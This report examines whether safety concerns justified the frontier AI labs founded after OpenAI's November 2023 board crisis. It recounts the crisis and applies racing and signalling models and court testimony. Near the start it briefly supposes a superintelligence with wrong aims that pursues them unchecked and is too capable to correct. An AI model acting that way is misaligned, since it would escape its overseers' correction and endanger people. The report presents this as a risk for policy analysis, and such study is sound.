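# Frontier AI labs founded after the 2023 OpenAI board crisis, and whether safety justified them

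## The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI and the labs in question

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. In the three years since, senior people from OpenAI and its rivals have founded new AI companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of those four directors, started Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI for the first weekend of the crisis, started Thinking Machines Lab. Yann LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, had started xAI some months before the crisis.

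Some of these founders said they were building advanced AI to make it safe. Others mentioned safety among several aims, and LeCun denies that AI threatens human survival. The question is whether safety justified founding any of these labs, or whether they would have had the same plans without a concern for safety.

### Why people who fear AI build it

A frontier lab is a company that trains general AI models at or near the highest level of capability, or that has the stated aim and the money to do so. Training is the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data. The definition excludes firms that only build apps on models they rent from others, but it can include a firm that has not released a model. Safe Superintelligence released nothing in its first two years, but Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The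 Economist that put its total reported funding at $8 billion.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, including when nobody is checking. That last condition is hard to meet because, as Singh points out, testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain, and a superintelligence with the wrong aims might be too capable for anyone to correct afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist with whom Sutskever did landmark work on neural networks in 2012, is among those who consider superintelligence a danger to the whole species, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*.

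The usual argument for building superintelligence despite its dangers is that somebody will build it anyway. The commercial and military rewards are so large that one careful researcher's abstention would change little. Supporters of this argument would therefore prefer that people who take the danger seriously get there first. They add that safety research needs the most capable models, since some failures may not appear in weaker ones, and that a leading company has more influence over rules and industry habits than an outside critic.

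OpenAI itself began with something like this reasoning. Musk recruited Sutskever to help found it, and *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) describes both men as worried about what artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task) could do to humanity. In its charter, OpenAI promised to develop AGI safely. The company still argues along these lines. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI gives human control of the future as its reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people. It adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders that control.

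Each new frontier lab founded on this argument makes its premise a little truer, because it adds a competitor, and competition is a large part of what people in the field complain about. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that rivalry between developers could make it harder to put safety first. OpenAI makes a related complaint. That same month, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also says that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs hold themselves to comparable standards.

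Researchers who fear AI can respond in ways other than building a frontier model, so it is fair to ask why a founder with those fears chose to open a frontier lab. Singh mentions Conjecture, a startup that has investigated an architecture with deliberately limited capabilities and reasoning that people could follow and control. Singh also mentions the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that looks for safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before a system goes into use.

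### The crisis, day by day

The events of November 2023 are hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 so that it could raise capital. Hetzner describes the result as a for-profit entity that capped the returns of investors such as Microsoft and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal, it stressed that most directors were independent, that the independent directors held no equity, and that the board's fundamental responsibility was to the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat.

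Six people sat on that board. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman, worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four votes were enough to remove the other two members.

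On the evening of Thursday 16 November, a co-founder texted Altman to ask him to join a video call the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). On Friday the board told Altman he was fired and announced it publicly almost at once. Microsoft had about a minute's notice. The directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example. Murati, then chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. He quit that evening. Three senior researchers also resigned.

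PBS traced the weekend of conflict that followed Altman's removal to the directors' refusal to give specific reasons. On Saturday 18 November the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, tried to reassure staff in an internal memo, saying that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board and had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. The same day Khosla Ventures, an early investor, said that it wanted Altman back. Some employees were thinking of quitting if the board did not restore him by the end of the weekend, according to Reuters sources cited in RTÉ's *Timeline*.

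On Sunday 19 November, Altman discussed returning to OpenAI and also considered starting a new company. Murati, whom the board had chosen to steady the company, was reportedly planning to rehire him and Brockman (Chloe Taylor, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*, 2023). The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Sutskever told staff that night that Shear would take over and Altman would not be coming back, according to a report that Fortune (2023) took from The Information. Altman decided the same evening to join Microsoft, which offered to put him and Brockman in charge of a new AI research group.

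Accounts of Shear's appointment differ by a day. Axios and RTÉ both list it under Monday, 20 November, but he must have accepted on the Sunday. In the statement he posted on taking the job, which he finished at 1 a.m. that Monday, San Francisco time, he described getting the call, consulting his family and spending the day in meetings (Shear, 2023).

Shear's statement is also the week's most informative document on why the board dismissed Altman, or at least on what the directors had told Shear. In a postscript, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job, that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he would not have taken the job without its support for selling OpenAI's models. He said the board had handled the removal "very badly". He promised to hire an independent investigator within thirty days, to speak to as many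 staff, partners, investors and customers as possible, and to rebuild the management team, with large changes to the company's governance if the findings justified them. When a reader asked him to restate his position on AI safety, he answered only that it was important.

On the morning of Monday 20 November, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter to the board. The count eventually reached about 745 of 770, by the commonly cited figure. The signatories wanted the directors to resign, appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of a position for every OpenAI employee.

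Their complaints went beyond Altman's dismissal. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reproduces the passage in which they accused the board of bad faith and of producing no evidence, and objected to the replacement of Murati within two days. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes their claim that the directors had told the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories meant this as an accusation, but taken literally, it is a position that a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity and none to shareholders could hold. It shows how much the two sides disagreed about OpenAI's purpose.

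Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, which demanded the resignation of the board on which Sutskever still sat. He had announced Shear's appointment the night before, and many people thought he had led the move against Altman. On Monday he wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and said he would do everything he could to reunite the company.

That left three directors, who held out for another day. They were prepared to test whether the employees would really quit, a person with direct knowledge of the talks said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), while investors looked for legal means to make the board reverse course. According to sources cited by RTÉ, the board had also approached the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, about taking the top job at OpenAI and merging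 the two companies, but neither happened.

The crisis ended just after ten at night on Tuesday 21 November, when OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new initial board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to remain from the old board. Many accounts date Altman's reinstatement to Wednesday 22 November because it was already Wednesday in much of the world. Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased" after about 72 very intense hours, and that this path had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

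A week later, on 29 November, OpenAI confirmed that Altman had returned as chief executive and Murati as chief technology officer, and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board, as Fortune (2023) reported. In their messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor announced that a board committee would oversee an independent review of the events. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and was discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI, though no longer as a director. He also thanked Shear for his dedication to AI safety.

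The statements made that week do not show a simple fight between people who wanted safety and people who wanted money, though many have read the crisis that way. The board complained about candour, and both Lightcap and Shear denied that safety was the cause, although neither had voted on the dismissal and both had an interest in calming people down. But Hetzner and Ivanova report that anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public. Later testimony, some of it from people who were present, adds detail but does not make the story simpler.

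The outcome is easier to interpret than the directors' motive. They had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but that power proved weak once nearly all the staff were ready to leave and a large investor had offered to hire them. Anyone who wanted a new company to keep putting safety first under pressure now had a reason to look for a stronger safeguard than a board vote.

### Which labs count

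New AI labs are now common enough to have a name, "neolabs". According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, with $23 billion raised between them, and found that fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Most fall outside this report, which covers only labs that date from after the crisis, train their own general models, and were founded or are led by people who held senior posts at a leading lab.

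Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case. Sutskever announced it on 19 June 2024, about a month after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Thinking Machines Lab qualifies through Murati and also through its chief scientist, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who came from Anthropic, according to Observer. AMI Labs qualifies through LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist. He had no part in the events at OpenAI, so this report uses the crisis as a starting date and not as an explanation for every later founding. Several other new labs meet the same conditions but gave reasons other than safety, which makes them useful for comparison.

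Shear is a borderline case. He later co-founded Softmax, an alignment research company, but he held his senior post at a leading lab for about three days, and Softmax is closer to a research venture than a frontier lab.

xAI fails the condition about dates. The Nevada business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), gives 9 March 2023 as the day on which X.AI Corp. came into being, a little over eight months before the crisis, and Musk announced the company to the public that July. Its chatbot, Grok, was already in use when OpenAI's board met to dismiss Altman. Nothing about xAI can therefore be a response to what happened that November. It belongs in the comparison anyway, because Musk made the same kind of claim as some of the later founders, namely that AI would be safer if he built it. He is also a very clear instance of someone who fears AI and builds it: IndustryWeek's *Elon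 Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) observed that the new company came to light soon after he had called for a general pause in AI development.

The last column of the table should be read with caution for Safe Superintelligence. On 26 August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 collected rumours in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that the company's first model was close, including a remark by the investor Gavin Baker that it planned to release one that month. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), published the same day, was also tentative, and neither outlet had a model to describe.

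| Lab | Founder | Former post | Founded | Stated aim | First public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy | Chief scientist, OpenAI | June 2024 | Build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | None by 26 August 2026 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Co-founder and co-chair, OpenAI | March 2023; announced July 2023 | Understand the universe | Grok, November 2023 |
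| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Public launch February 2025 | Build AI that extends human will and judgement | TML-Interaction-Small, which Murati presented in 2026 with a public release planned for later that year |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Late 2025 | Build AI that learns to predict how the world changes | None at launch |

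## What it means for a lab's founding to be justified by safety

Of the four labs in the table, only Safe Superintelligence includes safety in its stated aim. But sorting the labs requires a definition that depends on more than their wording. Musk argued for xAI partly on grounds of safety, though its stated aim is to understand the universe, and any company can put the word "safe" in its announcements while following the plan it would have followed anyway.

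### The definition

A lab's founding is justified by safety if the founder says they started the lab to make advanced AI safer, can explain how building AI would do that, and made a sacrifice for the sake of safety.

One way to apply the definition is to delete every mention of safety from the founding plan and ask whether the company would still hire the same people, train the same models and sell the same products. If it would, those mentions were safety language, meaning statements about safety that the founding does not depend on. Safety language can be honest. A founder who sets out to build a better coding assistant and promises to test it carefully may well keep the promise, but careful testing is not why the company exists.

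Many founders give other grounds for starting a lab, such as a scientific idea that they think the big labs neglect, or simply a product. They don't have to explain how their lab reduces the danger from AI, although they are still responsible for what they release. LeCun openly denies that AI threatens human survival. Unlike founders who never bring up the subject, he has made a claim that evidence can count against.

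"Justified" can mean that a founder offered safety as a justification or that the justification is good. The definition uses the first meaning and requires the founder to back the justification with a mechanism and a sacrifice. A founding could meet the definition and still leave the world less safe.

### The four tests

The definition gives three tests (reason, mechanism and cost), and a fourth, conduct, covers what the lab does after its founding. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a useful model for applying them because it argues for a safety-justified lab at unusual length. The company wrote it about two years after it started, so its account is partly hindsight.

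The reason test is whether safety is why the lab exists. Statements from before the launch count for more than statements made at it, and private ones usually count for more than public ones. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects emails that came out in litigation, including Altman's to Musk about what became OpenAI. These show how mixed even good evidence can be. In May 2015 Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". But a requirement for how a project is run is not a reason to start it, and the reason in the May email is at least partly about who gets there first. One reader who commented on the emails objected to drawing any sharp line between sincere ethics and self-interest, since people tend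 to believe what suits them. That seems right, and hardly anyone would pass a test of pure motives, so the test is whether the plan depends on safety.

To pass the mechanism test, a founder has to explain how building would help, in enough detail that the explanation could turn out to be wrong. Anthropic gives the usual argument that some failures may appear only in the most capable models, and adds that researchers can test some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, only on large models. On this argument, safety research needs an organisation that can work with large models and puts safety first. A critic could challenge this by showing that small models are good enough, or that researchers could get access to another organisation's large models.

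One test is whether the founder gave up something for safety that it would otherwise have kept. Anthropic reports that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. It began to deploy Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This is the company's own account, and the delay was temporary, but releasing Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November would have been worth something. A lab that sells no products doesn't meet this test if it has nothing ready to sell.

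Finally, conduct is about whether the lab kept its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it takes to check. The researchers turned eight commitments that companies first made in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for public evidence on each for 16 companies, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, so a company may have done more than its score suggests, particularly on security, where it may have good reasons to keep quiet. A founder's promise only to "take safety seriously"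 would be too vague to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and that companies publish what they did to meet them.

### The argument for one more lab

A founder could do well on all four tests and still be wrong to start a lab. Spelled out, the argument for adding one more has five premises:

1. Superintelligence is coming whether or not this lab exists.
2. The existing labs will not make it safe.
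3. A newcomer can reach the frontier, or can change the method by which others build.
4. The newcomer will keep its aim under pressure.
5. The safety it adds will outweigh the speed it adds to the race.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

The claim that superintelligence is coming anyway has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of which belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Every founder who uses this claim as a reason to build also helps to make it true. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises. One example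 is a person who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover held that only consequences matter, so taking the job would not be wrong if it truly changed nothing. He also warned that acts that seem to make no difference can have further effects that build on themselves, which he called spirals. In the case of AI, a famous scientist who starts a lab attracts investors and staff, and may convince other labs that they need to hurry. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* adds that people mostly use this argument when they would gain from the act or lose by refusing.

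There is also some reason to doubt that companies must race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. It models two profit-seeking firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to an all-out race. Once the more capable firm passes a safety threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Equally capable firms pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it. Self-interest can therefore produce restraint without government intervention. The founder can reply that there are more than two firms in reality and that they hide things from each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a two-firm model of this type by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden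 capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. On balance, the premise looks fairly strong if governments do nothing, although "anyway" overstates it.

The White House scores suggest that nobody should take the existing labs' safety on trust, though some of them do accept costly limits. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The company considered the model's cybersecurity capabilities too advanced for broad release, and gave selected technology partners access so that they could prepare defences. If one existing lab will do that, a worried researcher might do more good by joining it than by competing with it. A commenter on the OpenAI emails expected people like Musk to show surprisingly little interest in that option. A founder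 can answer that the most careful lab may not finish first, and that OpenAI's directors, whatever their motive, tried to change a leading lab from the inside and failed. The directors' failure is a stronger argument against joining OpenAI than against joining Anthropic.

Whether a newcomer can reach the frontier depends largely on money. OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless. By early 2017, by OpenAI's own account, they had realised that AGI would take vast quantities of computing power and far more capital. The sums new labs have raised since the crisis show that investors will fund a new lab if its founder has enough of a reputation, though funding does not guarantee that the lab will catch up. In an easier version of the premise, the newcomer never leads but shows the others a safer way to build. This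 takes less money, but the other labs have to copy it. Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a critical note on that company's core views, asked whether other labs would take any notice of its published safety work, and why. Most plausibly, they will copy a safety method if it is cheap or also makes their products better.

The money that gets a new lab to the frontier also makes it harder for the lab to keep to its founding aim. Matuschak complains that Anthropic said nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who in his view all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Experiments give this worry some support. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, taken from Domingos and Han, in which two players act as rival companies. In each round a player can develop safely, which costs something and brings one unit of progress, or unsafely, which brings one and a half units but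 adds to the risk of a setback. The game ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the player in the lead wins the prize unless the setback occurs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushes human players towards the unsafe choice. Companies may not behave like players in a game, but a new lab does start out behind.

Founders can weaken the pressure in advance by selling no products, taking money only from investors who accept delay, and keeping voting control. The cost test checks for these arrangements, but they can fail, as OpenAI's own safeguards did in November 2023.

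### The racing model

The fifth premise, that the added safety outweighs the added speed, is probably the hardest to defend. The best-known model of the problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is a success with probability *s* and otherwise a disaster. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

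Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

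*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

and a probability of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*). (If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions.) With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. The danger grows with the number of teams because each one is less likely to win, and so has less reason to care what its own recklessness would do if it did.

This result depends on what the teams know about each other. If they all know each other's capabilities, extra teams always add danger. If each team knows only its own, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. A founder could claim that real labs are in this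 situation, but labs publish their test results and hire each other's staff, so the founder would have to explain why they still know so little about each other's capabilities.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes another assumption, that a disaster hurts all the teams equally. This fits an accident that threatens everyone better than one that mostly ruins the lab responsible. But the assumption that matters most for a safety-justified founding is that all the teams are alike. None of them cares about safety beyond its own self-interest, so the model doesn't include the kind of careful newcomer that a lab founded for safety promises to be.

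Armstrong and colleagues did not include a team that always takes full precautions, but one is easy to add, although the resulting numbers are only illustrative. With two ordinary teams, and again with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If the careful team joins and the other two ignore it, it wins one race in 24, and the risk falls slightly, to about 48 per cent. If they treat it as one more ordinary rival, they lower their own safety levels to about 0.33, the careful team wins only one race in 81, and the risk rises to about 66 per cent. The careful team does little good because its precautions slow it down, and it does considerable harm if the others react to it.

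The founder's best reply is to reject the trade-off between safety and speed. If the new lab finds a safety method that doesn't slow development much, rivals have less to gain from skipping precautions. A lab founded to develop such a method therefore has a stronger justification than one founded so that careful people build advanced AI first.

Other work mostly counts against the premise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Some readers of the OpenAI emails think this has already happened once, when OpenAI's founding intensified a contest in which DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no real competition.

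Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is lowest when no team knows anything about capabilities, which would favour a lab that keeps its work secret. But hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to agree on a slower pace, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that secrecy also hinders public debate about the risks.

### Why a founder's words are weak evidence

Economists call a claim cheap talk when the listener cannot verify it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose response affects them both. The sender reveals only the rough range in which the truth lies, and the messages tell the receiver more when the two sides' interests are closer. If their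 interests are directly opposed, the messages convey no information, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* calls babbling. Founders and the public both want to avoid a disaster, so a founder's claims about safety convey some information. But a founder who needs money and staff may want people to believe the lab is safe whether or not it is.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an action can convince people when words do not. In his example, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are worth 2, but employers can't fully see who belongs to which group. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group a half. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, the less productive workers will not get *y* units if 2 − *y* is less than 1, and the more productive workers will if 2 − *y*/2 is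 more than 1. Both conditions hold for any *y* between 1 and 2, so education sorts the workers correctly even though it makes no one more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

The equivalent for a founder is a limit that would hurt an insincere founder more than a sincere one. Giving up product sales costs much less to someone who wanted to do safety research than to someone who wanted the sales. A policy brief from CSET, the Georgetown centre to which Helen Toner belonged, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI:

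- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.
- Sunk costs are built into a commitment from the start.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing outside checks.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with research that makes models easier to interpret.

Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of sincerity, since an insincere founder may expect to earn the money back. Public commitments are also weak evidence if nobody is likely to notice a breach. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. It can also be hard to tell what counts as a cost. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* thought that a warning about AI is more credible from someone with a financial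 reason not to give it, but that listeners struggle to work out what is in a company's interest.

Accepting a costly limit can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than using safety language, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of 200 founders are sincere about safety, and that 95 of the sincere founders and 70 of the insincere ones use safety language. Of the 165 who use it, about 58 per cent are sincere. Now suppose that 40 sincere founders and 4 insincere ones accept a costly limit. Of those 44, about 91 per cent are sincere.

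A founder who uses safety language but accepts no costly limit has about a 46 per cent chance of being sincere, slightly below the starting point, if the two choices are independent within each group. That is weak evidence of insincerity, because most of the sincere founders in the example accept no limit either. The strength of the evidence from accepting a limit also depends heavily on how few insincere founders do so. If 20 of them accepted it instead of 4, a founder's acceptance would raise the probability of sincerity to only 67 per cent.

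### Two hard cases

A founder might be deeply worried about superintelligence, say so in private, and give up a large salary to start a lab, yet be unable to explain how the lab would make anything safer except that careful people would work there. This founder passes on reason and cost but fails on mechanism, so the founding is not safety-justified. Sincerity does not offset the speed that another lab adds to the race. A founding is still safety-justified if its mechanism was plausible at the start but later failed. A good way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the founder could have said at the outset what result would show that the mechanism was not working.

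A founder who cares only about money, and talks about safety because it helps with recruitment, might run a lab that happens to publish a method that makes everybody's models safer. The world would be better off for that lab, but safety would not justify its founding, because the founder gave up nothing for safety and would have started the same company regardless of it. The distinction matters in practice because this founder would have no reason to publish the next method if keeping it secret were more profitable.

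Insincere founders are harder to identify when they accept a costly limit, perhaps because one important investor insists on it. Four of the 44 founders who accept the limit in the example are insincere, and public evidence at the time of the founding may not be enough to identify them. Their conduct might reveal it later, once the limit starts to cost more than the investor is worth.

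## Sutskever, Murati and Shear between the crisis and their new companies

The reason test gives most weight to what founders said before they had a company to promote. A lawsuit has made a good deal of such material public for Sutskever and Murati. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Before the trial began in a federal court in Oakland in April 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. According to techyes (2026), these included partial depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) from Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley.

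Nearly everyone who testified had something to gain or lose. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk presenting himself as defending OpenAI's original safety mission, and Altman replying that Musk had wanted to control the company and profit from it. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly meant to undermine a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati and Sutskever also run competitors of OpenAI. But Sutskever had a reason to soften his testimony about the company too, though he mostly didn't. He testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that it had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

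### The memo against Altman

The board told the public that Altman had not been consistently candid but gave no examples, although it had a 52-page memo of them from Sutskever. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records part of his testimony of 1 October 2025, Sutskever says he wrote the memo for the three independent directors, most likely because D'Angelo asked him for screenshots. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

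Many of the lawyers' questions to Sutskever were about management. He complained that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also complained that when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, Altman neither accepted nor rejected the conditions. Amodei later left to found Anthropic.

One episode did involve safety. OpenAI had a deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, and the lawyer who questioned him about it named the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

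The memo was a weak basis for such a large decision. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to the legal executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had also written that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Lightcap, but he did not check with Lightcap. He suggested people in the memo whom the directors could interview, but knew of no director who had spoken to them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

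Sutskever and Murati are therefore not independent witnesses on these points. Murati's own testimony is better evidence, because she described conversations she took part in. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that, in a recording the court heard on 6 May 2026, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her.

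### Whether the crisis was about safety

| Account | Cause given for the dismissal | Place of safety in it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board, November 2023 | Altman was not consistently candid | None stated | It gave no examples |
| Shear, November 2023 | None stated | He denied that any specific safety disagreement was the cause | He depended on what the directors told him |
| WilmerHale review, March 2024 | Loss of trust between the board and Altman | OpenAI's summary rules out product safety and security | OpenAI published a summary, not the full report |
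| Sutskever, October 2025 | Lying and setting executives against each other | One disputed safety review | Much of it came through Murati |
| Murati, May 2026 | She described deception and chaos among executives | The same safety review | She runs a competitor and had no vote |
| Toner, May 2026 | A "pattern of behavior", with no single cause | Altman resisted the board's oversight | She voted for the dismissal |

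WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, commissioned by OpenAI's new directors, is the closest thing to an outside judgement. According to the summary OpenAI published, the law firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Sutskever testified that the investigators interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the work, but that he was too far removed from the process to assess it.

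Toner's account falls between that summary and the view that safety was the cause. Fortune (2026) quotes her testimony that the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". In a May 2024 podcast interview, she had said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The directors seem to have dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, some of which concerned safety procedures. A part-time board can't inspect models itself. If its job is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity and it can't trust the chief executive's reports, it has a safety problem even if it objects to no particular release. But that is very different from dismissing him because it had discovered that a model was dangerous. Sutskever testified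 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He said the process, when it came, was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

The best evidence that safety mattered more than this is that the board considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that the proposal came on the weekend after the dismissal and would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other. Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Their willingness to hand OpenAI to a lab that gives safety as its reason for existing suggests that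 they cared about more than Altman's conduct, although they also needed a permanent chief executive.

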